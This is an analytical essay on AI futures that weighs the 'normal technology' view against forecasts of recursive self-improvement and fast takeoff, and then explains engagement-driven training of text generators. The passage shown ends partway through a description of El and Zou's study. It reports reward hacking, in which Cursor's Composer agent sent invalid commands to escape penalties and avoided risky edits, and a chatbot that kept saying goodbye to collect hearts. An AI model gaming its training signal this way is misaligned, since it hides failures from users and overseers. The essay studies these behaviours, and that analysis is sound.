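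Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research has become conformist, with more and more papers about one design, the transformer. In the comments on a post criticizing their view on the AI Futures Project's blog, the post's defenders replied that the efficiency of AI at a fixed amount of computing power doubles about every year. That rate is better evidence than a count of papers because it measures what the research achieves. It doesn't rule out a later slowdown, and one reader pointed out that the amount of data models need had not obviously fallen as fast.

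The same discussion also covered whether human intelligence is already near a ceiling. The defenders argued that if it were, the greatest minds should bunch just below the limit. A reader replied that they do seem to, since Einstein doesn't look vastly cleverer than Aristotle despite coming from a much larger population. Another reader pointed out that a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. This last point is the most convincing, because even if human brains have reached a limit, it may come from human bodies and so wouldn't apply to a data centre.

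The two camps also discuss different kinds of speed. The AI Futures team cites how quickly people signed up for ChatGPT, which is evidence of early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades refers mostly to adaptation. Fast sign-ups and slow reorganisation can happen together, and some historians see nothing strange in the pattern so far. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk given to historians in November, described people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it was boring.

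### What 2026 did to the argument

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position on misuse, the part of their view that persuades people least. The journalist Derek Thompson had praised their essay as among the best writing on AI and accepted its economic case, but he doubted that slow adoption would protect anyone from dangerous uses. They replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never claimed it would. A company has to change its workflows before it profits from a new model, but an attacker can use the model straight away. They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

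That reply is sensible, but it means that calling AI "normal" can reassure people about fewer risks. Unemployment could stay low while a handful of people used a capable model to do enormous damage.

The next day Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google hadn't released the prompt or the code, so nobody outside the company could check how much the agents had copied from the many student operating systems online. The five still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The agents had specialised roles, and one of them watched for cheating, so the project looks a lot like Drexler's division of labour.

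Both essays predate METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. That finding is consistent with their view, since faster progress inside a laboratory belongs to the invention stage. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, offers a related defence. It distinguishes "weak" recursion, in which a technology is a key input to its own production, from a strong kind, and warns against treating all use of AI to improve AI as a step towards disaster. It also reports the sceptics' point that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

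A view that can accommodate so much needs a test it could fail. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents have made a lot of progress towards that in one field. But Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't operate without supervision or perform any job from 2022 from end to end. On that evidence the test isn't clearly met, though people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general".

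### Where the two camps agree

Members of both camps acknowledged in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), that they had not settled their main disagreement. The AI 2027 camp still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual economic growth of the kind earlier technologies brought.

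An AI-generated abstract of Kapoor and colleagues' article gives a longer list of shared views. Both sides expect AI to matter at least as much to the economy as the internet has, and both consider alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, unsolved. They oppose letting AI control critical systems on its own, and they want developers to be open about their work and submit to independent audits. They also want governments to be able to track AI development and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. The list includes a prediction that AI will keep failing at routine tasks until at least 2029. That is surprisingly firm for people who think superintelligence could arrive within a decade, so it may be safer to read it as something both sides consider possible.

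Governments can do most of this without deciding who is right about takeoff. Restricting which models companies may release is harder to agree on. Someone who expects a self-improvement loop within a few years may think the restriction is justified despite almost any drawback. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to work badly, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather focus on making society harder to damage.

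## The view that general systems come soon and speed up their own development

Adoption is slow partly because it depends on people adapting. Invention is similarly limited by the supply of capable researchers, and those who expect general systems to arrive soon think AI is about to remove that limit.

### From Good to AI 2027

I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

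Much of Good's conclusion follows from his definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. That is no reason to expect anyone to build one. Good thought the builders would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. The developers of language models mostly skipped that step and got broad abilities by training on text.

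Yudkowsky and Bostrom were more concerned with what would happen next. In 2014 Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, effort and difficulty can both rise, and progress accelerates only if effort rises faster.

The current version needs less than Good's. The AI only has to be good at AI research, and the argument has four premises:

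1. AI research is itself a task. It consists of reading papers, proposing changes, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, nearly all of it on computers.
2. AI can learn that task, as it learned to program.
3. Better AI does it better, so improving the AI also improves the research.
4. Copies are cheap. Training a leading model costs a fortune, but running one more copy costs little.

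In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) give figures for the fourth premise. The chips used to train a leading model could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But they also point out that if an early AI researcher needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

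AI 2027 turns the premises into a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI to help with AI research. In early 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because experiments still need chips and extra programmers help less and less. Progress speeds up more when the models are also better than people at deciding what to try, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

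The scenario is more careful than its dates suggest, because its estimate of the speed-up already accounts for the usual objections. But the dates depend on many steps happening in order. If there were six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening on time, the chance of all six happening on time would be only about one in four. A late step would delay the scenario without showing that AI can't speed up its own development, so that claim needs a separate test.

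### A growth model with one unknown

Let S be the quality of AI software and I the total research effort so far. The simplest model is

S = I^r

with effort accumulating at a rate equal to S. This means that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. The exponent r is the return to research, or how many times software quality doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles the quality. If r is 2, it quadruples the quality.

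To double I, the AI has to do as much research as everyone has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Meanwhile the software doing the work has become 2^r times as good. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months:

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
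| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 | Growth slows |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | Growth accelerates |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that an infinite series of them has a finite sum. That sum is about 7.7 times the first doubling time, or just under four years here.

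The doubling cannot continue forever. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed amount of hardware can do. But they see no good reason to think those limits lie just above human ability, so software could improve a great deal before reaching them.

Even with r below 1, software could still improve quickly for a while. Eth and Davidson work through an example with r = 0.7, counting doublings of S rather than of I. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows with each doubling, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

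### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r for a fully automated laboratory, because none exists. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing how quickly software improved in the past with how quickly the work put into it grew. Most of the estimates come from one research group and appear in either Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* or Eth and Davidson's survey of its results.

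| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.5 |

Chess has the best data, because Stockfish is an open project with records of how many changes its developers tested and how much each accepted change improved its play. The estimate for chess is below 1, but only by about one standard error, which is weak evidence against an explosion. For the other software fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of published authors. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

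Eth and Davidson raise these figures to about 1 to 4 for AI software, because efficiency measures miss new abilities and some improvements multiply each other. They then lower the range to 0.5–2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, while the model holds the supply fixed. Both adjustments are closer to informed guesses than to measurements, and the final range includes both an explosion and a fizzle.

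Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used a different method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research input by OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022, and output by the falling cost of training language models. These figures put r close to 1. But they estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, only the other third grows, so they divide r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1.

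They also say the true value could be higher, because OpenAI's researchers borrow ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than in the companies. Counting university research would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. The estimates so far don't settle whether r is above or below 1, and the answer depends more on how chips are treated than on which field is chosen.

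The simple model also assumes that people no longer do any of the research. While they still do much of it, doubling AI's ability doesn't double research output. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, at this stage, acceleration can sustain itself only if a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model ability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They very roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is increasing.

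### Whether chips set the pace

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that limited computing power would prevent it. Even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. In Ho and Whitfill's version of the objection, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises effective effort by only about 26%. If researchers and chips are strict complements, like drivers and lorries, extra researchers would add nothing past a certain point, and no value of r could sustain the feedback loop.

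Eth and Davidson reply that with better algorithms, experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as it produces the useful result, and they could work on prompting or other methods that need little computing power.

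These replies work for ideas that behave the same way at small and large scale, but not for ideas that show their value only in the largest models, because those experiments grow with the models and use up the savings. History doesn't help much, since software and hardware improved together. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their output suffers. We would learn more from such an experiment than from another estimate based on published papers, though very few organisations could afford to test ideas at the largest scale.

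Training time is a separate limit. Training a leading model can take months, and no number of excellent researchers could cut that to five minutes. Eth and Davidson propose using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut a run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a bigger model. That could keep an intelligence explosion going, but the explosion would start later and its first few rounds would be slow.

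The supply of chips can also grow, because more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with the software one. When software research was fully automated, along with just 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this in the model as long as tasks were automated fast enough. That is a demanding condition, and people who raise bottlenecks as an objection mostly doubt that it will be met.

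### Research that is hard to check

A laboratory can check a faster piece of code in minutes, but it may need months and a large training run to find out whether a new neural network design is any good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that can be checked quickly. They also think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress is rapid until it is limited by a part of the research that AI hasn't improved.

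Suppose half the cost of training comes from a step that AI is good at optimising and half from one that it isn't. Even if AI makes the first step free, training still costs half as much as before. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

The objection applies more strongly to what researchers often call taste, the judgement of which questions are worth a month of work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that attempts to have models train better models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and strongly opposes building self-improving AI, said companies were now much closer to such leaps.

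Taste in AI research can eventually be tested, because a good idea produces a better model. An AI with mediocre judgement could compensate by trying more ideas, but every trial uses chips, so poor taste makes the shortage of computing power worse. Running more copies of the AI may not help much either. The newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* argues that more agents on one problem bring more repetition and waste, and predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

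Real-world experiments also slow progress. An AI can't find out whether a drug is safe, or whether a hospital will trust its schedule, without waiting for patients and staff. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* treats such obstacles as structural and doubts that faster model development will remove them. People who expect a takeoff can accept this for medicine and still reply that AI research happens mostly inside data centres. That reply is good for coding and mathematics, but weaker if the next generation of models needs data about work that nobody has written down. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, names both data and computing power among the obstacles.

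None of these objections is decisive yet. In a July 2026 note for METR, two researchers from Cunningham's co-authored paper reviewed the bottlenecks and didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They concluded that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, which is a weaker claim than predicting one and about as much as the evidence supports.

### Fast and gradual takeoff

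In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on a blog what an AI takeoff would look like. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could produce a general intelligence, and that a single project might then improve itself past the rest of the world very quickly. Hanson thought ability came mostly from content, meaning many specialised tools and pieces of knowledge. He argued that these accumulate slowly and that firms can trade and copy them, so one project would struggle to outgrow an economy full of others.

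Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. A single method produced models that can handle law, chemistry and programming, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than a slow assembly of separate tools would have. But the method needed an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies reached similar results within months of each other, much as Hanson would have expected.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the dispute measurable by defining a takeoff as gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a gradual takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes over 23 years to double.

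Whether a takeoff meets the definition depends on how quickly AI's output grows. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, works through the case in which AI can replace human workers one for one and its output triples every year. Set human output at 1 and hold it there:

| Years before AI matches human output | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
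| 3 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

A year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4, the first time the total has doubled in a single year. The total also doubled over the four years before that, if human output grew even slightly, so this takeoff barely counts as gradual. If AI output grew any faster, the takeoff would count as fast. The commenter had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% in the original post and had since raised it to 40–50%.

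A gradual takeoff could still give people little warning. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, which the post discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

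The table also shows how narrow products could dominate for years during a gradual takeoff. Four years before AI matches the output of everyone on Earth, it produces about 1% as much. The largest AI businesses at that point could easily be feeds and advertising, and anyone who used that year's income to predict the importance of general systems would badly underestimate them.

A laboratory might also use its best models on its own research before it sells them. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that automated workforces at the leading American laboratories would grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two of 2026. Someone scrolling through videos would see very little of that work. Still, the overlap can't last, because nobody could overlook AI doing a third as much work as all of humanity, as it does in the table a year before it matches human output.

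### Predictions that set this view apart

All three views are compatible with AI helping researchers write code, so more AI-written code doesn't favour any of them. The self-improvement view differs in predicting that AI progress will keep accelerating even after accounting for additional staff and chips. Drexler would agree about the feedback loop, but Modestino would not, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it leads to a fast takeoff.

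Companies that expect AI to speed up its own development should also use more of their computing power to run AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. On the other two views, companies have less reason to keep raising this share, because their chips should earn more by serving customers or improving feeds. However, a high share would show what a company expects, and the company could be wrong.

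If this view is right, the models should get better at choosing experiments as well as running them. If they spend several more years making code faster while people still supply nearly every important idea, that would count against the second premise. Economic growth should also eventually leave its historical range, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect.

This view would fail most clearly if laboratories handed almost all their research to AI and, for several years, their models improved only as fast as new chips arrived. That would show that AI can learn to do AI research, as forecast, but that the forecast of an explosion was wrong.

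## How a text generator is trained on clicks or reshares

A company can train a model to write better advertisements by rewarding it for clicks, much as a laboratory trains a model to write better code by rewarding it for passing tests. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with a model called AdLlama. AdLlama is well documented and closely resembles a model tuned on reshares to write posts.

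AdLlama works inside a tool for advertisers. An advertiser types an ad, for example for a bookshop, and the model suggests other wordings. The advertiser chooses up to five versions to run, and Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

Meta's earlier models for this tool learned by imitating examples of rewritten ads, which came at first from a larger language model and later from contractors as well. A model trained this way learns what the people who made the examples thought a good ad looked like, but its training data doesn't include whether anybody clicked.

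### Learning which text wins

Click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of views, depends on much more than wording. A restaurant ad with an appetizing photo may get a higher rate than an estate agent's ad regardless of the text. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers used old records from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same.

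They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and made about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate was the winner. They then trained a reward model to give every text a score, r, such that

P(text 1 beats text 2) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For each pair, training pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, and it pushes harder if the model had confidently backed the loser.

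Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The researchers also tried training a model to predict the click-through rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which a scoring model must do well to be useful for training a text generator.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs that it hadn't seen in training, only a little better than guessing. Some of the errors come from noise in the data. An ad with 2,000 views and a click-through rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks, and chance alone can easily add or remove eight. Two equally good texts will rarely tie, so one becomes the "winner" by chance, and even a perfect judge would get many such pairs wrong.

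Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba measured this effect in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* by training models on pairs of product titles with different numbers of views. A model trained on pairs with at most 100 views was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on pairs with more than 500 views.

Noise is also why Meta used clicks as a proxy for purchases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases are the real goal, but purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. If one click in fifty leads to a sale, the 60 clicks above would produce about one sale, too few to compare two texts. But an ad that falsely promised a free gift could get many clicks and few sales, and a reward model trained on clicks wouldn't score it lower for the lack of sales.

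### Raising the score and keeping the text readable

A reward model can score a new ad immediately, without showing it to anyone. The researchers started from their improved imitation model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They had it write variations of real ads, scored them, and adjusted its weights to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − α × length(y)

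Here x is the advertiser's text and y is the model's variation. The tuned model writes y with probability π(y | x), and the starting model would have written it with probability π₀(y | x).

- The reward, r(x, y), favours texts that the reward model expects to get more clicks.
- The middle term charges the model for moving away from where it started. If the tuned model is ten times as likely to write some text as before, the logarithm is 2.3 and the charge is 2.3β. Averaged over everything the tuned model writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
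- The last term charges α for each token, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

Training includes a divergence penalty because the reward model is only a rough guide, and it is least reliable on text unlike the ads it was trained on. Without the penalty, training could find a strange string of words that scores highly but persuades nobody. Staying close to the starting model, which already writes fluent English, also helps keep the text fluent.

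That wasn't enough on its own. The reward kept rising during training, but after a while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers dealt with this by choosing among versions saved during training, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

### Three drafts of one post

The same method would work for reshares if a developer had a reward model for them. Suppose a language model can write a sober, a pointed or an outraged draft about the closure of a local library. In this invented example, the drafts' starting probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their reshare rewards are 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. With these rewards, the outraged draft would beat the sober one in 88% of comparisons.

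Leaving out the length penalty, we can work out exactly how often the ideal tuned model would write each draft. At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one draft to another can't improve the total. That is true only if r − β × log(π/π₀) is the same for every draft, and rearranging this gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Each draft's new probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), scaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 2, the sober draft gets 0.70 × e^0.5 = 1.154 before scaling, the pointed one 0.25 × e^0.75 = 0.529, and the outraged one 0.05 × e^1.5 = 0.224. The total is 1.907, so the outraged draft's new probability is 0.224/1.907, or about 12%.

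| Draft | Reward | Before tuning | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 1.0 | 70% | 61% | 47% | 17% |
| Pointed | 1.5 | 25% | 28% | 28% | 17% |
| Outraged | 3.0 | 5% | 12% | 25% | 66% |

(Rounding makes one column add up to 101%.)

The model still writes mostly sober posts when the penalty is strong, but it writes outraged posts two-thirds of the time when the penalty is weak, although the audience's tastes are the same in every column. As the penalty weakens, the pointed draft's share rises slightly, then falls as the outraged draft takes its place, even though the pointed draft always scores higher than the sober one.

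A weak penalty can also make the model likely to write things that the starting model almost never writes. Suppose a fourth draft, a malicious lie about the librarian, has a starting probability of one in a million and the same reward of 3.0. At β = 0.5, it remains very rare. At β = 0.1, the formula makes it almost 700 times as likely as the sober draft. Real training might not reach that result, because it can reinforce only texts that the model produces during training, and the model might never produce this one. Developers also often stop training well before it reaches the result the formula describes.

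### What happened on Facebook

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The p-value was 0.0296, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

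The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%. Dividing total clicks by total views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives click-through rates of 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, although they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But it also gave Facebook's delivery system more versions to choose from, so part of the increase in clicks could have come from the extra choice rather than from better writing.

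Advertisers could also edit a suggestion, ignore it, or use it as inspiration for their own ads, so the trial measured the effect of giving people access to AdLlama, not the effect of publishing its suggestions directly. Because the comparison was with another model, we can't tell from the trial whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do, or whether it sells more. The trial is good evidence only that a model trained on clicks helps advertisers get more clicks than a model trained on examples does.

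Chen and colleagues used Alibaba's model to generate five titles for each of 200,000 products and tested them against the human-written titles for two weeks, on 5% of the platform's traffic. They then trained the model on 500,000 pairs in which its title had beaten the human one. To reduce noise, they ran the same test on a second group of shoppers and gave half weight to any win that didn't recur in the second group.

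Their training method, a version of direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. It reverses the formula from the library example. If the best model is the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), then β × log(π/π₀) can serve as the score. The developer can therefore train the generator directly on winners and losers.

A language model given only a simple prompt wrote product titles with a click-through rate 9.8% lower than that of human-written ones. After the model was trained on clicks, its titles did 4.8% better than the human ones in a two-week test on new products. After Alibaba began using the system on all its traffic in late 2024, the advantage was 1.1%, with a similar rise in revenue per thousand views. The human titles were often stuffed with keywords, so they may not have been hard to beat. Even so, the model's general writing ability wasn't enough to beat them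 without feedback from shoppers.

### Hearts and accepted code

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested each resulting version on at least a million prompts from real users.

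The researchers wanted to use hearts as a sign of user satisfaction. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, while average helpfulness scores fell by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28%, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, while helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Hearts were also partly a sign that the user was leaving, because users tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the more heavily tuned chatbot kept saying goodbye, sometimes turn after turn.

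Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a faster loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

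0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being right. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

This method requires feedback on the current model's own suggestions, which goes out of date as soon as training changes the weights. So Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer. Training on user reactions made the model interrupt people less because the reward penalized unwanted suggestions.

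By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In tests on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. The training data originally left out any attempt in which the agent sent an invalid command to a tool, so the agent learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it the penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and the engineers had to change the reward again.

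Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the feedback comes from real people who are trying to get something done. That is plausible for programming, where a user soon notices that the work isn't finished. The argument is less reassuring for social media, where a reader who enjoys a false story may share it and never find out that it was false.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for new models behind its coding assistant, Copilot, but a company can measure acceptance without using it as a training reward. For the Copilot model that suggests the next edit, GitHub describes reinforcement learning in which another AI model grades the suggestions.

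### Posts written for a simulated network

Researchers who want to study posts have a practical problem, since they can't easily publish thousands of experimental messages and wait for reactions. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, replaced the audience with a simulation. Their training loop works like this:

1. A small language model completes a sentence such as "Brexit is the most".
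2. Another model rates the sentiment of the result, s, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).
3. Each simulated user has an opinion, x, also between 0 and 1. Users who see the post engage with it if s and x differ by no more than 0.2, and their followers then see it too.
4. When the post stops spreading, the program counts the users who engaged. The reward is the square root of that count multiplied by a readability score.

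A divergence penalty keeps the model near its starting point, as at Meta. The model learned to match its audience, writing negative posts instead of its usual cheerful ones where opinions were mostly negative. Those posts got more simulated engagement than posts from much larger models that hadn't had this training. Where opinions were positive, it did about as well as the larger models. The researchers also ran the method on real follower networks from X, estimating people's opinions from what they had retweeted about Brexit and a 2016 Italian referendum.

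Simulated reshares are very different from real ones. The simulated users respond only to a post's sentiment score, so a brilliant joke and a dull remark with the same score spread equally far. Nothing else competes for their attention, and no feed ranker decides what they see. The simulation also treats sentiment as opinion, though the two differ. In the Brexit network, 1 means support for leaving the European Union, so a cheerful post in favour of staying could win over Leave supporters.

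The amount of engagement is unrealistic too. In the simulation, one generated post about Brexit engaged 2,799 of the 7,589 users, or 37%. Narayanan pointed out that on real platforms, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is usually below 1%. The most widely spread real tweets did tend to get higher predicted engagement, so the simulation isn't arbitrary. But the experiment mainly shows that a language model can learn to satisfy whatever rule the researchers set. El and Zou also used simulated audiences for their tuning, which increased disinformation.

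In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the most-liked 10% of a sample of YouTube comments about climate change. They estimated how popular the model's comments would be by averaging the likes on the most similar real comments. This training teaches the model to imitate popular writing. The estimate favours comments that resemble past successes, so a copy of a popular comment would score as well as the original, however often it had been repeated.

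### Has anyone trained a generator live on reshares?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that anyone has continually trained a text generator on reshares of its own posts. Meta trained AdLlama in a single round on clicks on old ads that people had written, and didn't feed the results of AdLlama's own ads back into it. Alibaba trained a generator on reactions to its own text, but those reactions were clicks on product titles. Cursor does keep training its model on live responses to its output, but those responses come from programmers accepting code.

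Feed rankers do use reshares, as Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* confirms for Instagram, but they only order posts that already exist.

AI-generated video feeds come closer, since one company can own both the content and the ranking. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of short AI-generated videos that would become more personal over time, and Neowin's *Meta launches Vibes video feed for AI generated content because why not* reported that viewers could rate a video "Good" or "Bad". A ranker can personalize the feed and use these ratings by choosing among existing videos, so neither feature shows that viewers' reactions train the generator. Vibes also let people remix the videos they saw, so a popular style could spread through copying even if the generator never changed.

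The lack of evidence may partly reflect what companies choose to publish. Meta's paper on AdLlama appeared about fifteen months after the trial ended, and a company that had tuned a model on reshares would have little reason to disclose it.

Suitable data is also hard to get. Advertisers routinely test several texts with the same picture and audience, but most people post something only once, so records of ordinary posts contain few clean comparisons. A post may do well because its author is famous or because the feed happened to show it to more people that day. An outside marketer who posts twenty times a day collects only 600 results a month, compared with Meta's 7 million pairs.

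A large platform could overcome these obstacles by showing different versions of a post to randomly chosen users. It could also train on rare feedback, as Meta did with hearts that appeared on one message in a thousand. Nobody has publicly shown a generator trained live on reshares, but the platforms have the data and the method to build one, so it is a realistic near-term product.

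## What training on engagement does to content and to people

No public example of such a generator exists, so researchers have had to study its likely effects in parts. They have trained language models on simulated audiences and on simulated users' ratings, and have experimentally altered the real feeds of consenting participants.

### Three markets with a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. A round of training went like this:

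1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
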